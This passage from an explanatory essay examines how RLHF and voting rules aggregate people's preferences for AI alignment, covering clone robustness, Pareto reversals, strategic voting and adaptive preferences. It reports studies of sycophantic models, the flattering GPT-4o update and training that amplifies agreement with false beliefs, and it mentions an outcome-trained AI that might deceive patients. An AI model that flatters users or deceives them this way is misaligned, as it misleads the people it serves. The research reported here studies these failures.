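The ratings also can't show how much more one person had at stake than another, because everyone used the same scale. A bad cup of coffee does little harm, so the losses could be larger for a feature that a few people depend on.

### Asking people for more

The worst-case limits apply to developers who ask each person for a single choice between two responses. Asking for slightly more information can remove much of the ambiguity. For example, everyone in the two populations that produced the 53% vote could answer the question twice, afresh each time. Then 47% of the first population, where people have strong and opposite preferences, would choose y both times, compared with 28% of the second, where everyone is nearly indifferent.

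The methods that recover a population's mix of preferences from two comparisons per person use a different pair of responses for each comparison, because people asked the same question twice will probably repeat their answer. These methods rely on assumptions about how a person's preferences over the two pairs are related. Halpern and colleagues report that, under similar assumptions, asking people to choose the best of three responses instead of the better of two can reveal nearly everything about the mix.

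With that information, a developer could pursue goals other than the highest average utility. For example, one response might give everyone a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a developer who wanted to avoid large differences between people would choose the first. One comparison per person may not reveal which response that is.

More information helps only if the method can use it to overrule the majority. Gölz and colleagues show that if a rule gives little weight to a response that loses to every other one head to head, the unavoidable loss remains however many comparisons each person makes. Most respected voting rules give such a response little weight, as do RLHF and Nash learning, but in the worst case it is the response with the highest average utility.

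Response times cost nothing to collect. A quick choice suggests a strong preference, and a slow one suggests that the two responses seemed about equally good. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses this to estimate the average preference of anonymous annotators with different preferences. The method assumes that everyone gathers evidence until it reaches the same threshold, which is estimated from the response times. But annotators may also be slow because they are careful or reading in a second language.

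The most direct approach is to ask people to rate each response numerically. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a reward model fitted to these ratings by least squares learns the average utility of each response, even with hidden context. In the first of the two populations above, it would score y at 0.24 and y′ at 0.40, so training would favour y′. Developers have mostly avoided ratings because people find them hard to give and use the scale in different ways.

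Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked about money instead. They start from a problem that arises even for a single person. If one model has better style on two prompts and another corrects a dangerous medical error on a third, the first model wins two comparisons out of three, although the medical correction matters far more. They prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the model a person prefers, because two people can agree about every pair of responses and still disagree about which prompts matter most.

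Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Each judgment took about 6 to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then compared two versions of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. One version used only the annotators' choices, and the other also used the amounts they would pay.

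In their first experiment, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred as a whole. The version with amounts chose a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for the version without them. In the 48 cases where the two versions disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. In a second experiment, with simulated preferences, using amounts raised the average reward by half.

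The third experiment used the real judgments to train two versions of a chatbot, one with the amounts people would pay and one without. On new pairs, the two versions matched people's choices about equally often, at 51.6% with amounts and 51.1% without. When the researchers weighted each pair by what people would pay, the version with amounts led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on differences of style, at 55.6% to 66.7%. The amounts had shifted training towards the improvements that annotators cared about most.

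This helps a developer decide which prompts matter more, but not whose preferences matter more. Whitfill and Slocum say they are modelling the preferences of one developer, not combining those of many people. Nobody paid anything, so annotators could exaggerate without losing money. The researchers also propose putting annotators on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by how much that person's answers typically vary. If someone would pay ten times as much as everyone else for every improvement, this adjustment removes the difference.

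## What do Conitzer, Russell and co-authors propose, and which errors would remain?

RLHF already applies a voting rule, usually without anyone having chosen it. Conitzer and colleagues think developers should choose the rule deliberately, using what social choice theorists know about the alternatives. Their 2024 paper grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, and its twelve authors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It is a position paper that argues for a research programme and contains no new theorems or experiments. Mishra reads Arrow's theorem as a limit on what RLHF can achieve, whereas Conitzer and colleagues take it as a reason to compare the many rules that meet most of Arrow's conditions. They expect a deliberate choice of rule to make AI systems fairer, people more willing to accept them, and feedback on questions of fact more accurate.

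### One set of rankings, three winners

Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the choice between rules with 23 voters who rank three options:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules give three different results:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
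- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes its ballots on. C goes out with six. Four of its voters move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at the head-to-head majorities, which form a cycle here. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, which leaves B first, C second and A third.

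The rankings can't tell us which of these winners is best for the group. Suppose everyone gets a utility of 1 from their first choice and 0 from their last, so that only the value of the second choice varies:

| Utility of a second choice | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for everyone | 8.4 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 11.6 | 14.4 | 17.7 |
| 0.9 for the four who rank C, A, B, and 0.1 for the rest | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.3 |

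B is best in the first case, C in the second and A in the third, but the ballots are the same in all three. Any rule that picks a single winner from the rankings alone will be wrong in at least two of them.

### Where a vote could enter training

Conitzer and colleagues start from a version of RLHF in which one annotator ranks the responses to each prompt and the developer trains the reward model on these rankings. They first propose replacing the annotator with a jury. Each juror ranks the responses, and a voting rule combines the rankings into a collective ranking, which is used to train the reward model. If the 23 voters were a jury, the developer would have to say openly which rule decides between A, B and C. But the collective ranking leaves out the margins. A reward model trained on the Borda result would learn that C is better than B, but not that C won by a single point.

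The second proposal combines preferences later, using ratings:

1. The developer trains a model that predicts how a person with given characteristics would rate a response.
2. The developer draws a large sample of characteristics that represents everyone the system will affect.
3. For each response, the developer combines the predicted ratings of everyone in the sample into one score, for example by averaging them.
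4. The language model learns to produce high-scoring responses.

Suppose the college adviser from the previous section can either mention the Pell Grant or leave it out. Students from high-income families rate mentioning it 4 out of 10 and leaving it out 6, while low-income students rate them 9 and 2. If 90% of the annotators come from high-income families, leaving the grant out has the higher average, 5.6 to 4.5. If 40% of the students who will use the adviser have low incomes, a representative sample would favor mentioning the grant, 6.0 to 4.4.

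Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose whether to approve responses, rank them, give a range such as "between 7 and 9", or comment freely. A language model would then convert everything into numbers. Predicted ratings are reliable only for people, prompts and responses similar to those in the training data. If hardly any low-income students took part, their predicted rating of 9 would be little more than a guess.

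A third group of proposals uses the same predictions to simulate a vote. Simulated voters could pick a winning response to each prompt, and the developer could then train the language model to imitate the winners. With a rule that selects several winners, the model could present three typical answers as a list. The most radical version skips this training. Whenever a user asks a question, the system generates many candidate responses, simulates a vote among a representative population and returns the winner. With 20 candidates and 1,000 simulated voters, each question would require 20,000 predicted ratings, but the developer could change the voting rule without retraining the language model.

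In a fourth proposal, ethical principles serve as the voters instead of people. Annotators justify their rankings of responses by saying how well each response satisfies each principle on a fixed list. The system then learns to rate responses by each principle separately and to combine those ratings.

An example in the paper shows that combining judgments criterion by criterion can produce contradictions. Suppose a model should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One evaluator thinks an answer is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and a third thinks it is both. Two of the three find the answer safe and two find it helpful, but two also think the model should not give it. One common solution is to consider only consistent sets of judgments and choose the one closest to what the evaluators said. If several sets are equally close, somebody still has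 to choose between them.

### Who votes, and do the votes count equally?

Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone an AI system affects, rather than whoever the data platforms recruit. If asking them all is impractical, a developer could select a representative group, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Groups that disagree deeply could have separate AI systems, though systems with different goals might conflict.

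They also question whether votes should count equally. A developer might have reason to give some evaluators more weight because they are more experienced, or less because they merely repeat what others think. Unequal weights would violate anonymity, one of May's conditions for majority rule. Using Nitzan and Paroush's competence weights would also require measuring competence, which is difficult.

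Another open question is whether to correct for biases in how people answer. For example, people may become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences, as researchers found when they asked about allocating kidneys to patients. Correcting such effects requires a model of what people "truly" value, and Conitzer and colleagues doubt whether such values always exist. A correction might also remove useful information, and a developer could abuse the correction to discard inconvenient feedback.

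### Near-duplicate responses

They stress independence of clones as one criterion for choosing a rule, meaning that adding a near-copy of one option should not change whether some other option wins. In their example, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins under plurality rule with 48%. The Borda count, which reward models approximate, is also sensitive to clones, as the earlier example of a paraphrased answer showed.

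Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard RLHF has this weakness and propose a correction. They represent responses as points in a space where similar texts are close together. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. A comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. A near-copy therefore takes most of its weight from the original and hardly affects anything else. If we added a near-copy of B to the 23-voter example, and 11 of the voters slightly preferred it to the original, B would beat C by 36 points to 35 in an ordinary Borda count. C would still win if B and its copy shared B's original weight.

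In a test, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave the highest scores to descriptions about romance, but after the team added near-copies to the data, it gave the highest scores to those about art. With the weights, adding the near-copies barely changed the scores. Procaccia and colleagues say that the test does not show how common the problem is in practice.

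The guarantee assumes that people value similar responses similarly. A measure of distance between texts might rate "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" as nearly identical, although confusing the two doses could kill someone.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

RLHF can violate the Pareto condition because a reward model must score every response with the same parameters. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward models, which score a response by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results. They proved that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry method, or many similar methods, can reverse a unanimous preference.

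For example, in a case based on theirs, suppose the only features are detail and politeness. Of the annotators, 60% like both equally, and 40% dislike detail and don't care about politeness.

| Response | Detail | Politeness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks the responses X, Y, Z, and the smaller group ranks them Z, Y, X. The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.27 and politeness a weight of zero. If we add a near-copy of each response, one of them can be a version of Z with 0.02 more politeness and 0.01 less detail. Everyone prefers this version to Z, because the larger group values the added politeness more than the lost detail, and the smaller group likes having less detail. But these small differences hardly affect the fit, so the weights stay almost the same, and the new version scores below Z.

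Ge and colleagues designed a rule that avoids this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the rule fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the responses that some set of weights could still put there, and picks the one with the best head-to-head record. It never places a response above one that everybody prefers. The rule works if each annotator's ranking fits a linear model, but real rankings may not.

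More recent work tries to keep the usual way of training. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy treat principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, as the voters. A reversal would then mean that a response scores higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. They think avoiding such reversals matters more in this setting, because a few principles agree more often than many people do. They prove that more flexible reward models, including small neural networks, can still reverse unanimous preferences.

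Better data can prevent this failure in an ideal case. A linear reward model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every kind of difference between responses evenly and all the differences are the same size. In the example above, politeness would have to vary as much as detail does. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy suggest that developers could get closer to them by reweighting comparisons or collecting extra ones.

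In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) add a separate correction to each response's linear score. They find the smallest corrections that make the scores respect unanimous preferences and as many majority preferences as any cycles in them allow. These corrections exist only for responses in the data, so the linear part must score new responses alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises mistakes in the linear part. On a dataset of real annotators' preferences, the linear part of this second version had about 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model.

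### Strategic voting and manipulation

All of this assumes that people report their preferences honestly. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that no rule can always make honesty the best policy. If at least three options can win, voters may hold any ranking, and the rule picks a single winner without using chance, then either one voter is a dictator or somebody can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. In the 23-voter example, two voters acting together can do so under each of the three rules:

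| Rule | Honest winner | Misreport | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C | Two of the nine B, C, A voters report B, A, C | B |
| Instant runoff | A | Two of the nine B, C, A voters report C, B, A | C |
| Ranked pairs | B | Both C, B, A voters report C, A, B | C |

In every case, the voters who misreport prefer the new winner to the old one.

Ratings are easier still to manipulate if the developer averages them. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10, and two others give it 6. The average is 5 if everyone is honest, but the first evaluator can lower it to 4 by reporting 0. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way. If the developer uses the median, an evaluator who only wants the collective rating to be close to their own has no reason to lie.

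The median doesn't reflect how far the other ratings are from the middle, so it would favor the 90 users who slightly prefer shorter replies over the ten blind users who need image descriptions. It also no longer prevents strategic rating when evaluators care about which response wins. Suppose three evaluators rate one response 4, 6 and 8, and another 4, 7 and 5, in the same order. The first response wins with a median of 6 to 5. The second evaluator prefers the other response and can make it win by rating the first one 0, which lowers the first response's median to 4.

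Paid annotators may have little reason to do any of this, but members of the public who know that their answers will shape a widely used AI system would have more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem for voting rules learned from data. It also reports that learned auctions can appear to reward honesty during training because the search for profitable lies was too weak to find any.

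The people who design a vote can manipulate its result, as voters can. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, includes those who decide who has standing, how to measure people's values and how to combine them. A designer might give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, or choose a defensible rule because it produces the result they want. Someone who had seen the 23 ballots could make any of the three options win by choosing a respectable rule that favors it. Publishing the rule before collecting the votes would prevent this.

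Outsiders can also change which values get counted by spreading disinformation, keeping rivals from voting or, at the extreme, killing them. Baum argues that past genocides of Indigenous peoples have already made their values rarer in any worldwide vote. Some ways of changing people's values, such as teaching ethics, are not bad. But Baum points out that a vote cannot supply the standard for telling good influence from bad, because that standard helps determine the vote's outcome.

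### Which errors could the programme reduce?

The programme helps people with unusually large stakes most, provided the developer collects ratings and not just a jury's rankings. Suppose the 90 users rate an assistant without image descriptions 6 out of 10 and one with descriptions 5, while the ten blind users rate them 0 and 10. The totals are 540 and 550, so the assistant with descriptions wins, though it would lose any majority vote. The margin is small because the scale limits how much a blind user's need can count. The result would flip if 11 of the 90 exaggerated their preference by one point.

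The claim of greater accuracy is plausible for mistakes that are common only among the people a developer recruits. Conitzer and colleagues reason that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. If 60% of people in one country believe a false rumour about a vaccine, but only 30% of people elsewhere do, a jury drawn from that country will probably endorse the rumour. If only a tenth of a large jury comes from that country, about 33% of its members will believe the rumour, so the jury will almost certainly reject it.

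Diversity does not help with a mistake that most people everywhere share, though giving more weight to people with relevant expertise might. Simulated voters add even less, because one model's errors affect all the ratings it predicts. A simulated majority of 1,000 people contains no more evidence than the judgments of the real annotators it is based on.

The technical repairs can even entrench factual errors. If every annotator believes that antibiotics cure colds, a reward model that always respects unanimity must score a response recommending antibiotics above one that correctly advises against them. Without the repair, the model might have ranked the two correctly by accident.

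The same reasoning applies to a majority that wants what is bad for it or is willing to harm others. If everyone with a vote wants the cheapest possible meat, whatever this does to the animals, every rule that meets the Pareto condition must rank that policy above kinder but more expensive ones. If only a majority wants it, some rules may give a different result, since the Borda count can reject a majority's favourite. But the result depends only on how people rank the alternatives, so the same rule could just as easily reject the majority's favourite when the majority is right.

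Some of the paper's suggestions would let a developer intervene. Correcting for behavioural biases might help people who choose things they will regret, and representatives for animals, or a principle against cruelty, could protect those without a vote. But someone has to decide which choices are biased, how many votes the representatives get, and how much weight the principle has. If the public decides by majority vote, a majority that doesn't mind harming animals can give the animals' representatives too few votes to affect the result.

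## What happens when most people prefer what is bad for them?

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant about his plan to leave his job and open a café. One response praises the plan, and another points out that the rent would be higher than the café's likely income. He clicks thumbs-up on the praise, though he might have preferred the warning if he had already known about the rent. Whether the café would make his life better is a separate question. Gabriel distinguishes these possible targets for AI: revealed preferences, which are what people's choices show; ideal preferences, which are what people would want if they were informed and reasoned well; and interests, which are what is good for them.

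Ballots and annotators' comparisons record only what people choose, so they don't show whether the choice is good for them. A voting rule's distortion doesn't show this either if utility means how much people want an option. Even a rule with a distortion of 1, the best possible score, can then give people what they most want and still leave them worse off.

### How preference and welfare come apart

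The simplest cause is a false belief, like the man's belief that his café would make money. Many false beliefs are widespread. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which the typical respondent in a rich country underestimated how many of the world's children are vaccinated. If an AI planned foreign aid, a public with that belief might want it to spend too much on vaccine delivery. A developer could ask people what they would prefer if the belief turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan consider this only a partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs may still influence their answers. The developer also has to know which belief to ask about.

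People can also know the facts and still choose what feels good now over what they want in the long run. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often when asked what they expect from AI. The same people may not enjoy hearing the truth about, for example, their own business plan.

Preferences can also adapt to poor circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster defines adaptive preferences only by the process that forms them, an unconscious way of easing the pain of wanting something out of reach, and not by any objective standard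 of wellbeing.

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with the result. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to want very little, so satisfying their preferences is a bad measure of how well they live. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) examines this problem among women with few opportunities. She and Sen would instead look at what people are able to do and be.

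Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* says that few writers dismiss adapted preferences altogether. A singer who loses her voice and comes to love teaching has adapted to what is possible, and it would be strange to tell her she doesn't really want to teach. But suppose that speakers of a minority language have never had software that works in it, and most of them say they don't need an AI assistant that speaks it. A vote would count this as contentment. Asking how strongly they feel wouldn't help, because they would give the feature a low rating.

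### Do people prefer flattery?

The best evidence about short-term appeal concerns sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts that they also analysed existing comparisons and found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views.

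In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that every one of these posters did, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version and half to one that disapproved of their conduct. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They still rated its responses 9% higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In related experiments with invented conflicts, participants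 wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read a sycophantic response apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

These experiments had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, the comparison model was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. Participants may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the flattery.

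In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of one model: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged the user's views. Of these people, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic version. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen version gave the most useful advice.

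The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom had regular conversations with one of the three versions. At the end, satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent similar amounts of time with other people, and the researchers found no significant differences in mood, intellectual humility or how well people felt others understood them. The harm was therefore small and limited, and it appeared in conversations that the researchers had designed around situations where uncritical support could be harmful. A three-week trial is also too short to show the effects of years of flattery.

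The harm is easier to see when a question has a correct answer. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out the rule behind a set of numbers, which was that they were even. Only 5.9% of those who used an ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random even numbers. The chatbot's examples tended to fit what participants already believed, which gave them little reason to reconsider.

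Newer models still have the problem. In November 2026 Naveed and Fain reported tests of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, under different instructions:

| Instructions to the model | Agreed with the user's stated opinion | Accuracy when the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

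The opinions were about contested questions in AI language research. The accuracy figures come from a test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer.

Naveed and Fain also had 200 people discuss policy questions with the model and 198 use it to improve emails. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than every other version. But making the model more sycophantic did not significantly raise their ratings, so a developer who wanted approval had little reason to do it. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails. These results show that sycophancy persists in a recent model, but because that model is small, they are weak evidence of how common sycophancy is in the strongest models.

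### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, user approval helped to make GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI released the update responsible on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April because of the sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the sycophancy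 worse, since it can favour agreeable responses.

Approval from users also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product, and these users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' reactions and later described this as "the wrong call".

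OpenAI's users favoured sycophantic responses with their clicks, even though the company's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. In a public vote, people who value truthfulness might likewise choose an honest assistant if the ballot listed principles, but a flattering one if it listed responses to their own messages.

### How training magnifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. Suppose a user says antibiotics cure colds. The original model agrees in 20% of its responses and corrects the user in the other 80%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all agreeing responses get one score and all correcting responses get another.

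If 52% of annotators prefer the agreeing response, its score under the Bradley-Terry model is higher by log(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.08k), where k is the strength of the push towards high scores. The light push in the first section corresponds to k = 1, and the stronger one to k = 10.

| Strength of the push (k) | Responses that agree with the false belief |
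|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 20% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 20 | 55% |
| 50 | 93% |

If 48% of annotators had preferred agreement instead of 52%, a push of 10 would have cut the share of agreeing responses to about 10%. A small change in annotators' preferences can therefore determine whether training makes the error less or more common.

In general, responses within each group have different scores. If p is the original share of agreeing responses, training changes it by

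p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(k × score) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. If the original model almost never endorses the false belief, p is close to zero and there is little to magnify.

Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can also outweigh all the others. Suppose every correcting response scores 0, while 99% of the agreeing responses score −0.1 and the other 1% are so charming that they score 1. The correcting responses score higher on average, and a push of 1 lowers agreement from 20% to 19%. But a push of 10 raises it to 98%, because the model learns to give the charming responses nearly every time.

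If the Bradley-Terry model fits annotators' choices between agreeing and correcting responses, the agreeing responses have the higher average score exactly when the average log-odds of preferring them is positive. Agreeing responses can therefore win most comparisons and still score lower on average. For example, if they get 55% of the vote in nine pairs out of ten but only 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds is about −0.11.

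This bias favours whatever the user believes, so balancing the annotators politically may not remove it. Annotators might prefer a response that agrees with the user, whether the user says that a tax cut will pay for itself or that it won't. They may find agreement kinder or share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also judges the responses. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT users do judge responses to their own messages when they click thumbs-up.

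To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong answer or an objection. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated more candidate responses and kept only the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

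They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract

(1/k) log(m₁/m₀)

from the score of every agreeing response whenever this number is positive. In the antibiotics example the penalty is 0.08, and agreement stays at 20%. Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction in training, though they report that earlier researchers reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. To apply it, a developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false, and the annotators' votes can't provide that information.

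### Would a different voting rule help?

Changing the voting rule cannot correct an error that most voters share. The flattering assistant has 54.6% of first choices, so it wins under any rule that always picks a majority's favourite. Another rule might reject it, but not because flattery is bad for people.

Ratings don't help here as they did with the blind users, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study also rated the sycophantic responses higher. Collecting more ratings would only make the average more precise.

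A developer can get a different result by asking a different question. The Reddit forum's members disapproved of conduct that the models endorsed, which suggests that people are stricter about strangers' quarrels than about their own, so annotators could judge advice given to somebody else. Users could also rate a response again a month later. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Later ratings should help when people come to regret their choices, but not when their preferences have adapted, because they may still report being satisfied. Deliberation might correct voters' false beliefs, but people may like a response even when they know it is flattery.

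### Should developers aim at preferences at all?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even for an AI system with a single user. The paper describes preferences as something people construct from their values and reasons, often when someone asks them to choose. The man with the café plan values both encouragement and a secure income, and he may have no fixed rate for trading one for the other. His preferences may also change over time, or differ between a conversation about his dreams and one about his savings. An AI system meant to match his preferences would then have to choose which ones to match. The standard theory of rational choice can't settle this, because it requires preferences to be consistent but includes no test of which ones are acceptable.

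One proposal is that AI systems should meet the standards that suit their social role, as a good assistant or adviser would. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains that, on this view, an annotator's comparison is a judgment about which response better meets such a standard. A developer could therefore ask annotators which response a good adviser would give, instead of which one they like.

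Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards. Kazeev and Phan object that people with bad values may negotiate bad standards. They would instead aim for competence, judged by results such as whether a café survives, and require every system to be accurate, honest and lawful in pursuing it. Public preferences would still determine matters such as tone and legitimate trade-offs between values. But somebody has to set these requirements, and people whose preferences conflict with them would be overruled.

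The obvious objection is that overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalistic. People usually know more about their own lives than an AI company does, and many would say they have a right to make their own mistakes. A company that may overrule its users for their benefit could also use that power to benefit itself. Appealing to what people would want if they were better informed does not fully answer the objection, because someone still has to work out what they would want.

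The objection is weaker against honesty than against control. An assistant that mentions the rent leaves the man free to open his café. Deceiving him for his own good would be different, and Kazeev and Phan warn that an AI system trained only on outcomes might learn to do this. It might, for example, exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. They call sycophancy and paternalism "mirror images" because one deceives people to win their approval and the other to improve their lives. Their honesty requirement rules out both.

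However, honesty does not determine how much criticism to offer. Someone who knows the risks and asks only for encouragement isn't being deceived, and it would be hard to justify forcing a lecture on them. A setting would let each user choose how much criticism to receive. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants mostly chose flattery even after trying the alternatives, so letting users choose might not protect their welfare.

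The paternalism objection is stronger when it defends an individual's choice than when it defends a majority's. If a vote made the sycophantic version the only one available, the 45.4% who preferred a neutral or challenging assistant would be flattered against their will. Adapted preferences are a different case, because a developer who builds an assistant for the minority language, although most of its speakers said they didn't need one, gives them a new option without forcing anyone to use it.

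## What if the majority would harm others, or some of those affected have no vote?

A majority that chooses a flattering assistant mostly harms itself, but other majorities might knowingly harm the people they outvote. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Thomas Cederborg imagines a very powerful AI that decides what to do from the wishes of billions of people, using a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. In his extreme case, a solid majority of 51% agree about everything, including that it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49% as much as possible.

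### Why the rule has to comply

The 51% prefer their favourite option, which includes the persecution, to any alternative. That option therefore wins every head-to-head vote and is the Condorcet winner, so the AI must choose it. As in the earlier vote between two assistant settings, the result doesn't depend on how little the majority gains or how much the minority loses.

Allowing lotteries doesn't help. Suppose someone proposes a 10% chance of persecution and a 90% chance of peace. Everyone in the majority would rather have persecution for certain, so certain persecution beats this lottery by 51 to 49. It beats every other lottery for the same reason. Maximal lotteries, which always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists, would also choose persecution.

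The majority may not get the persecution it wants if its members disagree about something else. Suppose 26 of the 51 want high taxes and 25 want low taxes, all of them care more about taxes than about the persecution, and the 49 don't mind what taxes they pay. Persecution with high taxes then loses by 74 to 26 to peace with low taxes, and persecution with low taxes loses by 75 to 25 to peace with high taxes. But the 51 would outvote either peaceful option in favour of persecution with the same taxes, so no option is a Condorcet winner. The result is a majority cycle, and the rule may or may not choose persecution.

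Real majorities also face obstacles that the AI in the example does not. The politicians they elect have limited powers, courts can block them, and persecution takes money and the cooperation of many officials. The victims may also fight back. If persecution is worth 0.01 units to each member of the majority and a civil war would leave each of them 10 units worse off, a one-in-a-thousand chance of war is enough to cancel the benefit. Cederborg argues that these obstacles are why majorities like the one in the example cause little trouble in ordinary elections. No government can oppress 49% of its people without expense or risk, but a sufficiently powerful AI could. Today's chatbots have no such power, so the argument is about systems that might exist later.

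### Adding up how strongly people feel

Instead of counting votes, a developer could add up everyone's utilities, so that the victims' suffering outweighs the majority's slight pleasure, but would first have to put those utilities on a common scale. One method is to rescale them so that each person's utilities have the same variance, a measure of how much they differ from option to option. Cederborg points out that this can give one very unusual person control of the AI.

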